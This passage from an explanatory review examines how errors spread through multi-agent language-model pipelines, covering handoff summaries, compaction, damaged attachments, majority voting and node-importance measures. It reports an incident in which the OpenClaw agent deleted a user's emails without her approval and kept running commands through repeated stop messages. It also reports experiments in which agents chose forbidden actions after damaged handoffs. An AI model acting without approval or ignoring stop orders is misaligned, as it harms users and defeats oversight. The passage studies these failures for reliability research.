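| Compared with a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Through several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The middle column combines handoffs that omitted the blocker with handoffs that still described it but no longer told the next agent to stop. After several rounds of summarising, 73.6% of handoffs had lost the description of what was missing, so much of that loss was omission. With repeated assurances of low risk, 63.9% had lost the instruction to stop but only 37.5% had lost the description, so at least 26.4% (63.9 − 37.5) still described the problem without telling the next agent to stop.

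The experimenters created these pressures on purpose, so the rates don't show how often ordinary pipelines weaken a blocker. They also told the acting agent to trust the handoff and not to stop for mere caveats, which led to some of the forbidden actions.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, to two versions of the acting agent. The agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time, but only 1.6% of the time when told to check for visible authorisation. The handoffs were unchanged, so another agent without that instruction could still have made the same mistake. A test of only the final action would have missed the damage.

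Restoring all four parts of the blocker to the same handoffs reduced forbidden actions to zero. In a separate test that restored one part at a time, adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the description of what was missing reduced them to 73.4%. This supports the distinction between information that is present and information that determines what the agent does, but the experiment's setup partly guaranteed this result, because the acting agent had been instructed to stop for an explicit blocker. A summary format that kept the blocker's fields also prevented every forbidden action, although it still weakened or lost the blocker in 27.8% of runs.

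The models differed widely in how often they weakened or lost the blocker, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Across all conditions, including the unchanged handoffs, DeepSeek V4 Pro weakened or lost it in 70.4% of runs without thinking and 64.8% with thinking. However, it chose forbidden actions more often with thinking (58.3%) than without (43.1%). GPT-5.4-mini weakened or lost the blocker in 22.7% of runs and never chose a forbidden action. In a smaller test of 68 runs per configuration, the stronger GPT-5.4 preserved the blocker well without thinking, weakening or losing it in only 2.9% of runs, but the rate was 17.6% with thinking.

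### The deleted inbox

An agent can also lose an instruction when it summarises its own history. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, many agent products replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. In effect, the agent writes a handoff to itself and continues without the original text.

In early 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted and archived hundreds of emails without the approval of their owner, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

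Yue's explanation fits how the product works. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had given the instruction in the chat, which compaction summarises. OpenClaw also has a memory file that survives compaction, but the agent added the instruction to it only after the deletions.

The explanation still rests on Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the explanation to her. She was not certain that the lost instruction was the only cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but might have missed one.

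Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had broken it. That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule.

A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. Screenshots on Willison's weblog show that she sent three such messages in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent continued to run commands. She finally ran to her computer and shut down the agent's processes.

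## Damaged documents and misspelt questions

Rereading the original request can restore what an agent left out, but it usually can't repair input noise, because that noise is there before the first agent starts.

### Damaging an attachment

In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) ran the same tasks with intact and damaged attachments, then compared the answers and the steps that led to them. The 32 tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and each had at least one attached file. A coordinator model chose which specialist agent, such as a data analyst or a fact checker, to call next, and the agents shared their results through a common memory.

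| Attachment | Examples of damage |
|---|---|
| Tables | Swapped columns, wrong labels, changed units, symbols inside numbers |
| Documents | Scanning errors, altered numbers, missing sections, shuffled paragraphs |
| Images | Blur, low contrast, a watermark, a covered area |
| Audio | Background noise, changed speed |

The experimenters mostly damaged the text or table that a parser had extracted from a file, because parsers misread intact files more often than they receive corrupt ones. Real parsers make similar mistakes even on clean pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives examples in which parsers changed a percentage in a business plan and added a digit that made a software timeout ten times longer.

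### Finding where two runs part

One example in the study is a request to find the division with the highest quarterly revenue growth. The parser misreads some merged header cells, so later steps take figures from the wrong columns and the analyst calculates impossible growth rates. The planner then retries the extraction with other settings, adds cross-checks and considers other ways to read the table, so the run takes nine steps instead of three.

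This example is an illustration, but one measured run also grew from three steps to nine after the experimenters put symbols into a spreadsheet's numeric cells. The longer run still produced the same answer as the clean run.

To compare two runs, Mazhar and colleagues reduce each to a list of events, such as which agent the coordinator chose, which tool ran and whether the tool succeeded. They ignore the content of the messages. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer list gives a score from 0, for identical paths, to 1:

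d = edit distance / length of the longer list.

Turning a list of three events into a list of nine takes at least six insertions, so the distance in the revenue example is at least 6/9, or about 0.67.

Lining up the two lists also shows the first event where they differ. In the revenue example, this is the decision to send the work for validation instead of continuing the analysis. The error began earlier, when the parser misread the headers, but the lists match at that point because the parser reported success in both runs. The first difference therefore shows where the system's behaviour changed, which may be several steps after the error entered. Mazhar and colleagues suggest finding the origin by working backwards through a log of which outputs each step used.

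The timing still helps decide where to put a check. Damage that makes a file hard to read tends to make the runs diverge within the first tenth of their length. A subtly altered number may have no visible effect until an agent uses it in a calculation. In the revenue example, checking that the headers lined up before passing on the table would have stopped the error at the first handoff.

### Changed paths and changed answers

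The study has 614 pairs of clean and damaged runs on GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B. The table divides them by whether the damage changed the path, the answer or both.

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same path | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different path | 40.3% | 39.9% |

The study counts a run as recovered if it gives the same answer as the clean run, even if that answer is wrong. The paper's abstract, however, describes runs like the 40.3% as recovering correct answers.

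Some paths would also have changed without damage. When the experimenters repeated clean runs of 20 tasks, most pairs of runs followed the same path, but at least a quarter differed by a distance of about 0.12 or more. This check covered only the paths, so it doesn't show how often the answers would have changed by chance.

The 15.3% are the hardest failures for a monitoring system to catch. In one task, the experimenters added a watermark to an image of fractions. The same agents ran in the same order and used the same tools as without the watermark, but the final list left out some of the fractions. Runs in this group used about as many tokens as clean runs, so a monitor that looks for failed tools, repeated attempts or high token use would miss them. Catching these errors requires checking the content, such as by reading the image a second time.

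The 40.3% create the opposite problem, because an alarm for unusual behaviour would flag many of these runs even though the answer had not changed. They used a median of 1.5 times as many tokens as the clean runs, and a strict limit on retries or spending could stop the extra work that preserved the answer.

Runs in which both the path and the answer changed are easier to notice, especially when they stop early. About a quarter of all runs with a changed path stopped early. Early stops were typical of damaged audio, where a failed transcription left the later agents with nothing to work on.

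In this experiment, the answer changed in 77% of the runs that kept their path (15.3 / 19.8), but in only 50% of those that took a different one (39.9 / 80.2). An alarm for changed paths would have missed 28% of the changed answers, and half of the runs it flagged would have kept the same answer.

These rates don't apply directly to a product. Every run in the comparison had damaged input, but most files that users submit are probably sound, so an unusual path might be a useful sign of a bad file. A live system also has no clean copy of each run to compare with, so it would have to learn what a normal path looks like.

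Token use was no better as a warning. Runs that used more than twice the usual number of tokens gave a correct answer only 16.3% of the time, but runs that used less than 1.2 times the usual number did so just 23.8% of the time.

The share of damaged runs that took a different path to the same answer was 48.6% with GPT-5-mini, 38.3% with Qwen and 35.4% with Llama. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on stronger models. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested agents running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with questions about documents, but without adding damage. The best score, 66.9%, came from Claude Opus 4.6 working from text that a parser had already prepared. This suggests that strong agents still benefit from good parsing, but it doesn't show how they respond to a bad parse.

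### Voting on misspelt questions

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer is a simple way to remove occasional mistakes. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (November 2025), Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues tested whether this also protects against noise in the question.

Their "agents" are repeated, independent answers from one model, with 1 to 25 answers in each vote. The agents do not exchange messages. The experimenters used six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 3 families, and four sets of mathematics problems.

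They added three types of noise: random punctuation marks at three levels of intensity, typing errors aimed at the most important words, and real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The table gives average accuracy over all models and problem sets. The last row averages the paper's separate results for each problem set.

| Answers in the vote | Clean | Heaviest punctuation | Targeted typing errors | Wikipedia misspellings | Gap between clean and Wikipedia misspellings |
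|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 65.2% | 66.9% | 60.6% | 8.2 points |
| 5 | 76.0% | 71.8% | 73.6% | 67.4% | 8.6 points |
| 10 | 78.9% | 74.7% | 76.3% | 70.2% | 8.7 points |
| 25 | 80.8% | 76.4% | 78.3% | 72.1% | 8.7 points |

Voting improved accuracy on misspelt questions, and a vote over ten answers to them was slightly more accurate than a single answer to the clean versions. But voting helped about as much on clean questions. Retention under the Wikipedia misspellings was 0.88 with one answer and 0.89 with 25, so the misspellings reduced accuracy by almost the same proportion with or without voting.

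The averages don't support Alavi and colleagues' conclusion that five to ten agents largely neutralise punctuation noise. For the heaviest punctuation noise, the gap grew slightly, from 3.6 points with one answer to 4.4 with 25.

The gap also varies widely between problem sets. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the Wikipedia misspellings lowered the score by 19.0 points with one answer and by 18.9 points with a vote over 25. On MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, they barely lowered the score, even without voting.

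### Why more votes repeat the mistake

Majority voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a clean question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%. A majority of five answers is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. If a misspelling reverses the two rates, a single answer is right 40% of the time, a majority of five 32%, and a majority of 25 only 15%.

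*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the Condorcet jury theorem as the standard account of when voting works. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Alavi and colleagues' voters were all the same model reading the same damaged text, so they were likely to fail for the same reason.

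One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. In the noisy version, "with four" became "Width four". The model took this to mean that she baked four muffins, left those eggs out of the calculation and answered 13 × 2 = $26. (The paper's own commentary on the example also gets the arithmetic wrong.)

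A basic spellchecker would not flag "Width", because it is a real word. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of document parsers, classifies substitutions of this kind, such as "form" for "from", as major errors. The duck question also had errors in most of its short words, so the 19-point loss on GSM8K may reflect many more errors than most users would make.

The misspellings did less harm to a larger model from the same family. With 25 votes, they lowered Qwen3-4B's GSM8K score by 20.8 points and Qwen3-14B's by 9.7. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on the strongest current models.

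Combining different models might also help, if they don't fail on the same words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the result of a vote stays the same under a given range of input changes if more than half of the voters agree on it and each of those voters gives the same answer under those changes. Adding copies of a model that fails on the damaged text doesn't help meet this condition.

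Voting also helps less when agents take many steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that voting added at most two points on such tasks, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier work on questions answered in a single step. An early wrong action can lead an agent into further errors, and repeated runs may make the same early mistake. On 5.5% to 10% of tasks, the runs consistently agreed on a wrong answer, so agreement between runs does not prove that the answer is right.

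### Rewording that changes the workflow

In some systems, a planner model designs the workflow after reading the request, so the request's wording can change which agents run and how they connect. In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on 1,255 coding, mathematics and question-answering tasks. They wrote five variants of each request: a paraphrase, a version with added requirements, and three with increasing amounts of noise. In their printed example, the light noise is chatty filler such as "or nah", and only the heaviest version contains spelling mistakes.

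Their consistency score has two parts, both from 0 to 1. The node score compares the steps and their order, and the graph score compares which steps lead to which others. Suppose the original request produces the workflow "convert, price, check, report" and a paraphrase produces "convert, price, report". All three steps in the new workflow match, but they cover only three of the original four, so the node score is

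2 × 1 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.86.

The original workflow has six pairs of steps in which one comes before the other, and the new one has three of those pairs, so the graph score is 0.67. A workflow can therefore lose its only check and still get a fairly high score.

The table gives the average of the two scores for three planners. AFlow searches for one workflow per task type, while ScoreFlow and RobustFlow design one per request.

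| Change to the request | AFlow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Added requirements | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Light noise | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Moderate noise | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The first row shows that AFlow and ScoreFlow often produced different workflows even when the wording stayed the same. Paraphrasing lowered ScoreFlow's score by only 0.08 from that baseline, so much of its inconsistency did not come from rewording.

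A planner can score high without understanding the request. AFlow was more consistent under heavy noise than with clean wording, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a tendency to fall back on a generic workflow. A request with added requirements may need an extra step, so a low score does not always indicate a fault.

RobustFlow trains its planner in two stages. In the first, the planner learns to produce the same workflow for every variant of a request. In the second, it generates several candidate workflows for each group of variants. RobustFlow ranks these mainly by how well they perform, with a small bonus for those that appear most often. Further training teaches the planner to prefer the highest-ranked workflow for every variant in the group.

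The scores in the table compare different planners, so they don't show how much one model improved through training. RobustFlow's planner ran on Qwen3-32B, ScoreFlow's on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and AFlow's on GPT-4o-mini. Some of RobustFlow's advantage may come from its model.

Greater consistency did not make the workflows more accurate. On two sets of programming problems, RobustFlow's workflows averaged 87.8%, compared with 88.3% for AFlow, 90.3% for ScoreFlow and 94.7% for FlowReasoner, another planner. GPT-4o-mini ran every workflow.

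For a task that comes up often, a developer can avoid repeated planning by fixing the workflow in advance. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) compared plain-text workflows with versions compiled into explicit steps and handoffs. Under the strongest changes to the environment, the compiled version kept all of its performance, while the text version fell to 80%. The test did not include reworded requests, but rewording a request can't change the structure of a workflow that the system doesn't rebuild each time, though the agents inside it could still misread the request.

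## Which nodes do the most damage, and whether anyone sees them

Once a workflow is fixed, its developer can work out which node most needs protection. The developer might suspect the nodes that nobody looks at, such as converters, routers and summarisers, because their mistakes can pass through the system unnoticed.

This suspicion involves two properties of a node, structural influence and visibility. Structural influence is how much the node's failure affects the final result, and visibility is how much of its output people see through the product, tests or logs. Several studies have measured influence, but none appears to have measured visibility for individual nodes.

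### Birnbaum's measure

Reliability engineers have a standard measure of influence, which the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum introduced in 1968. It is the system's chance of success when a node works minus its chance of success when that node fails:

importance of a node = P(success if the node is right) − P(success if the node is wrong).

Wolfram's *BirnbaumImportance* describes a component's importance as the reliability gained by replacing a failed component with a perfect one. According to Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, engineers use such measures to rank components roughly.

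In the cable-pricing system, suppose that each of the five nodes is right 90% of the time, that they go wrong independently, and that no node repairs another's error. The quote is right if the converter, the writer and at least two of the three analysts are right. The chance that at least two analysts are right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

so the whole system succeeds 0.9 × 0.972 × 0.9 = 78.7% of the time.

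The quote is right with probability 0.972 × 0.9 = 0.875 when the converter is right, and never when the converter is wrong, so the converter's importance is 0.875. The same calculation gives 0.875 for the writer. An analyst affects the result only if one of the other two analysts is right and the other wrong, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The converter and writer must also be right, so each analyst's importance is 0.18 × 0.81 = 0.146.

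| Node | Importance if every node is right 50% of the time | 90% | 99% | Who sees its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converter | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.990 | Anyone who opens the log |
| Each analyst | 0.125 | 0.146 | 0.019 | Anyone who opens the log |
| Writer | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.990 | The contractor |

The converter matters as much as the writer, but the contractor reads only the writer's output.

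The 50% column gives the share of combinations of the other nodes' states (right or wrong) in which a node decides the outcome, so it depends only on the system's structure. The University of Oslo course notes *STK3405* give this share as 1/2 for each part of a system that needs two of its three parts to work. An analyst's share is only 1/8, because the converter and writer must also be right.

As the nodes become more reliable, the converter's importance approaches 1 and each analyst's approaches 0. Better models would make the vote even more effective against independent mistakes by the analysts, but the system would still have no protection against a mistake by the converter.

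The measure also indicates where an improvement would help most. A perfect converter would raise the system's success rate from 78.7% to 87.5%, while making all three analysts perfect would raise it only to 81.0%.

### When the analysts fail together

These figures assume that the nodes fail independently. Miziuła and Navarro, in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, point out that several definitions of Birnbaum importance agree under that assumption but differ when components depend on each other.

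Suppose the three analysts run on the same model and share a blind spot, so that all three are wrong on 10% of plans and right on the rest. In the logs, the quote would be right 81% of the time when the first analyst was right and never when it was wrong, so the first analyst's importance would appear to be 0.81. But if an experimenter forced only the first analyst to be wrong, the other two would outvote it whenever they were right, and its importance would be 0.

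The zero means that repairing one analyst would not help, and the 0.81 reflects the weakness all the analysts share. Injecting faults into one node at a time measures only the zero, so it can make a group of nodes look safe when they are exposed to a common-cause failure.

### Injecting faults node by node

Real pipelines differ from this model because a fault does not always cause an error, and later nodes sometimes repair errors. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured each node's influence by experiment. A language model planned more than 100 different workflows for instruction-following, mathematics and programming tasks. The researchers then injected faults into each node in turn and reran everything after it, recording over 15,000 runs.

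They used three types of fault, in proportions based on an earlier analysis of how multi-agent systems fail.

| Type of fault | What the experimenters did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The node misreads its task | Changed its instructions | 28.6% |
| The node lacks context | Removed some or all of the history from earlier nodes | 18.7% |
| The node does its work badly | Replaced its output with a wrong or inconsistent one | 52.7% |

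A node's vulnerability is the average drop in final accuracy across these faults. This differs slightly from Birnbaum's measure because it compares a broken node with one performing normally instead of a perfect one. Breaking the converter in the cable system would lower the system's success rate by 78.7 points, which is the converter's importance (0.875) multiplied by its normal success rate (0.9).

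Final nodes were the most vulnerable, followed by first nodes and then middle nodes. Ro and colleagues explain that later nodes can often correct an error made in the middle, but no node comes after the final one to correct its errors. First nodes do more damage than middle ones because a misreading of the task can affect everything that follows.

If the later nodes repaired half of the converter's errors, the converter and the writer would no longer be equally important. The converter's importance would fall from 0.875 to 0.437, while the writer's would rise to 0.923 because the writer would receive correct prices more often. Bu and colleagues' mathematics pipeline also performed worst when the fault was in its last stage.

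Nodes with more incoming links were also more vulnerable. This may partly reflect their position, because final nodes, such as the writer, often combine the work of several others.

The number of outgoing links made little or no difference. The cable system shows how this is possible, even though a node that feeds many others can spread an error widely. The converter matters because every route to the quote passes through it. If it fed one analyst instead of three, its importance would still be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

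### Where the checks go and what they cost

Ro and colleagues turned these findings into a rule for placing a limited number of checks. The final node gets a check first, followed by the first node and then the middle nodes, starting with those that have the most incoming links. In the cable system, a developer with only two checks would put them on the writer and the converter, which also score highest on Birnbaum's measure.

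This rule gave higher accuracy than placing the same number of checks at random or at even intervals. Two of the three benchmarks in this test had also supplied tasks for the fault injection, so the result is limited evidence that the rule works in new fields. The comparison also did not vary what the checks could read, which matters because a check at the end can catch an early mistake only if it has something to compare the result with, as Bu and colleagues showed with their blind inspectors.

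The complete Sherlock system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over workflows without checks. Where it places the checks accounts for only part of that gain, because Sherlock also chooses the type of check for each node. One type has the same model revise its answer, another takes a vote over several answers, and a third has a larger model criticize the answer. The workflows ran on Llama-3.1-8B and the larger critic was Llama-3.3-70B, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model.

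A single check increased the cost of producing an output up to 53-fold and the time up to 29-fold. Sherlock trains a small model to choose checks by weighing the expected gain in accuracy against the price. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of AFlow, the workflow-search method.

To save time, Sherlock lets later nodes start before a check has finished. If the check changes the answer substantially, Sherlock discards the work that depended on the old answer and reruns those nodes. Checks often leave the answer unchanged, so little work is usually wasted. Starting early cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark, compared with waiting for every check.

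### Changing one agent's output

A fault injection test needs tasks with known answers, but *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents without them. It changes one agent's output and measures how much the workflow's final output changes. A language model writes the replacement, which should be as different as possible from the original but still a valid response to the agent's input.

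The score has two parts. One measures how much the final text changed, and the other measures changes in which agents ran and in what order:

score = 0.6 × (F − wA) + 0.4 × W.

Here F is the difference in meaning between the old and new final outputs, A is the difference between the agent's old and new outputs, and W is the edit distance between the two sequences of agents. The weight w is the share of agent calls that had not yet finished when the change was made, including the changed agent's own. Subtracting wA is meant to keep an agent from scoring highly just because its own output changed a lot.

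This correction gives higher scores to agents near the end. Suppose changing the first agent in a chain of four has the same effect as changing the last, with A = 0.4 and F = 0.5 in both cases and no change in the sequence. For the first agent, w is 1, so the score is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.06. For the last agent, w is 1/4, so the score is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.24, four times as high.

Giloni and colleagues tested the method on 30 artificial workflows running on GPT-4o, with 230 tasks in total. Ten were chains and ten had an orchestrator. In the other ten, a router read the request and sent it down one of several fixed chains.

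They compared CAIR with two measures of graph centrality, which depend only on how the agents are connected. Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Eigenvector centrality scores a node highly if its neighbours also score highly. The table shows how often each method picked the same leading agents as a reference ranking.

| Workflow | Same top agent: CAIR | Betweenness | Eigenvector | Same top two agents: CAIR | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
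|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 35.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 84.0% | 42.0% | 57.0% |
| Orchestrator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Router | 93.3% | 0% | 0% | 93.3% | 0% | 0% |

In chains, eigenvector centrality found the top agent more often than CAIR did. With an orchestrator, all three methods found the top agent, but centrality did not help rank the others, probably because all the workers occupy the same position in a star-shaped graph. With a router, centrality never found the top agent. The graph contains every branch, but each request uses only one.

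The reference ranking was itself an estimate, because nobody knew the agents' true influence. Giloni and colleagues trained a statistical model on 150 runs of each task to predict the final output from how much each agent had changed its input, then calculated how heavily the prediction relied on each agent. Where this ranking differed from CAIR's, human reviewers usually preferred CAIR's, so a low score in the table does not always mean that CAIR was wrong.

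A larger limitation is that CAIR measures change, not harm. If the writer in the cable system gave the right price in a completely different style, CAIR would count that as influence. If the converter's length changed from 304.8 to 340.8 metres, the quote might change by only one number, and a measure of overall meaning could score the two versions as almost identical.

Giloni and colleagues used the CAIR ranking to decide which agents needed a filter for toxic text. Filtering only the top half of the agents cut running time by 27.7% compared with filtering all of them, but the rate of non-toxic output fell by 4.8%. With an orchestrator, that rate fell by 13.2%, so the lower-ranked agents still produced text that needed filtering.

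The ranking also takes a long time to calculate for large workflows, because each change requires rerunning every later agent. In the longest run tested, with 13 agent calls, the analysis took 24 minutes for one request. Giloni and colleagues estimate that 15 requests with 70 calls each would take about a week.

### Removing, replacing and improving agents

Removing an agent is another way to test its influence, but it does not always identify the agent most worth improving. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of changing an agent, using the same four kinds of team as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The teams ran on GPT-5.4 and were tested on planning, office work, web research and programming.

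The researchers removed an agent, replaced its model with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, or improved its prompt with an automatic optimiser. They also asked a language model to predict what would happen without the agent, which takes less compute.

For each method, they measured how evenly importance was spread over the team, on a scale from 0 (one agent had all the importance) to 1 (every agent was equally important). These are the results for the Minecraft planning task.

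| Change | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent removed | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Removal predicted by a model | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| Model replaced | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Prompt improved | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 |

In the two kinds of team with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrated measured importance on fewer of them than replacing their models or improving their prompts did. A centralised team can't work without its orchestrator, but giving the orchestrator a different model may change little. Measuring importance by removal therefore mixes an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. In the decentralised team, replacing models concentrated importance the most.

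When Lu and colleagues improved the prompt of one agent, the average success rate was 44.2% if they chose the agent by removal and 48.0% if they chose it by testing the improved prompts one at a time. An indispensable agent may already be doing its job well, in which case a better prompt adds little.

Some agents made the results worse. On the office tasks, removing the most harmful agent raised the success rate by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%. On the harder web research tasks, removing even one agent lowered the success rate.

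Models were unreliable at predicting what would happen if an agent were removed. On the planning task, their predictions did not match the real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted that the team would succeed without the agent. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini. To measure a node's influence, developers apparently have to run the system without it.

Removing one agent at a time usually gave a similar ranking to the Shapley value, which averages an agent's effect over every possible combination of teammates, and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The rankings agreed much less on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role. Removing either one made little difference because the other could do its work. The analysts in the cable system pose the same problem, since each has low importance but the system fails without all three.

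The ranking also depends on what the developer wants the system to do. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a team of medical agents running on GPT-5-mini, by replacing each agent's model with Qwen 3.5 27B. The ranking of agents by their importance to diagnosis was almost the reverse of the ranking for medical ethics. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points.

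An agent's responsibility for past failures can differ from all of these measures. An agent may contribute to many errors and still offer little room for improvement, as Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *IF-MAP*. They choose which agent to improve by fitting a model of how the workflow responds to changes in each agent's prompt. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses fitted responses to locate the node where a fault began.

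### How far a workflow relies on a link

A node can be influential because of one particular handoff. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, measure a workflow's reliance on a link in two ways. They either remove the link or keep it and replace its messages with filler that contains no information. In both cases, the score is the resulting drop in accuracy:

reliance on the link = accuracy with the link − accuracy without it,

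reliance on the content = accuracy with the original messages − accuracy with filler.

The two scores can differ. If a node waits for a signal before starting, removing the link may stop the workflow even if the message contains nothing useful. Replacing the message with filler would keep the signal, so accuracy would hardly change. In the cable system, replacing the converter's message to one analyst with filler would probably do little harm, because the other two would outvote that analyst, but if all three messages were filler, no analyst would have the length.

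Li and colleagues also tried to estimate whether the receiver could have found the information elsewhere, which is close to re-derivability. They compared each message with the other text available to the receiver. They dropped this measure because it mostly reflected how many other messages the receiver had. Similar wording is a poor test of whether a node could rebuild a missing fact. For example, a node could calculate the "304.8 metres" in the converter's message from the "1,000 feet" in the building plan, even though the wording differs.

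*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) studied links in two enterprise assistants in commercial use. In one of them, a rewriter rephrases the user's question before a planner chooses the search tools and merges their results. Users normally see only the final answer, so the handoff from rewriter to planner is hidden from them.

The study ran 500 requests three times each and compared the runs. Its first measure is sensitivity, the size of the change in the receiving step's output divided by the size of the change in the sending step's output. A value above 1 means that differences grow across the link. The second is how much more often the receiving step's output changes when the sending step's output has changed:

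lift = P(receiver changes if sender changed) − P(receiver changes if sender did not change).

The link from the rewriter to the search step had a sensitivity of 1.128 and a lift of 0.994, so the search results changed almost every time the rewritten question changed, and hardly ever otherwise. The link to the planner from another hidden step, which classifies the request, had a sensitivity of 0.857 but a lift of only 0.041, so the planner's output was hardly any more likely to change when the classification changed.

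A developer who looked only at the average sensitivity would miss large jumps in individual comparisons. On the links where differences grew on average, they shrank in 52% to 65% of comparisons but grew by more than half in 12% to 23%, and in extreme cases about sevenfold. Changing a single word in the query could be enough to retrieve different documents.

Neither of these measures shows that the rewriter causes wrong answers. Each covers only one link, and a later step might ignore the different documents or find the same fact in them. Both measures also count every change, including improvements.

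### What people can see

The product displays the output of some nodes, and tests check the output of others. For many nodes, the output is visible only to someone who reads the log of a run.

Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI* describes a fault that the developer found only by reading such a log. In a research system, one agent argued for a technical proposal, another argued against it, and a third read both cases and was supposed to write a balanced analysis, but its analyses kept leaning to one side. The developer traced this to the opposing agent's search tool, which returned a single generic result, while the other agent's searches returned three or four solid pieces of evidence. The third agent gave more weight to the better-supported case, and the system reported no error.

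This illustrates how a hidden tool call can affect the final text, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. Sentry sells monitoring software, so it benefits from the conclusion that developers need to read their logs. The post doesn't report a run with the search repaired and everything else unchanged. The story is also slightly puzzling. The developer complains that the analyses argued against proposals that deserved support, but a weak opposing case should have made the analyses more favorable.

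People can see an output without noticing its errors. When Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o to look for false figures in company reports, it found 72.0% of them in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the last agent's. Some of the false figures had probably disappeared by then, which may explain part of the drop. If human readers have the same difficulty, mistakes may be hardest to spot in the output that users see. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring visibility, but it measures only how easily an auditor finds errors, not whether anyone looks for them.

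Tools can direct a developer's attention to hidden nodes. *PROTEA* (2026) describes one that scores every node's output and lists failed nodes first, then those with warnings, with the lowest scores first in each group. This makes the nodes more visible, but it ranks each node by the quality of its own output, so a badly performing analyst would appear above a slightly faulty converter even though the converter's error would do more damage.

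Logs can also record how an injected fault spreads. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) combines logging with fault injection, although it tests delays rather than wrong content. A one-second delay in the first model call lengthened a simple two-agent workflow by an average of 1.05 seconds. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, the same delay added an average of 48 seconds and a median of 14. This method could in principle trace a wrong figure through the system.

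Designers can sometimes make errors easier to see without changing the topology. If the cable quote included the converted length as well as the price, the contractor would see "340.8 metres" and could compare it with the 1,000 feet on the plan.

### Whether hidden nodes have more influence

The structure of the graph partly determines which nodes do the most damage. A node is highly influential if every route to the final result passes through it and nothing later can repair its errors, whether or not anyone sees its output. In a chain of five nodes that are each right 90% of the time, all five have the same Birnbaum importance, 0.9⁴ = 0.656. If users see only the last node's output, the other four equally influential nodes are hidden.

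But this happens because most nodes are hidden, not because hidden nodes tend to have more influence. The four hidden nodes in the cable system are the converter, with an importance of 0.875, and three analysts, with 0.146 each. Their average is 0.328, well below the writer's 0.875.

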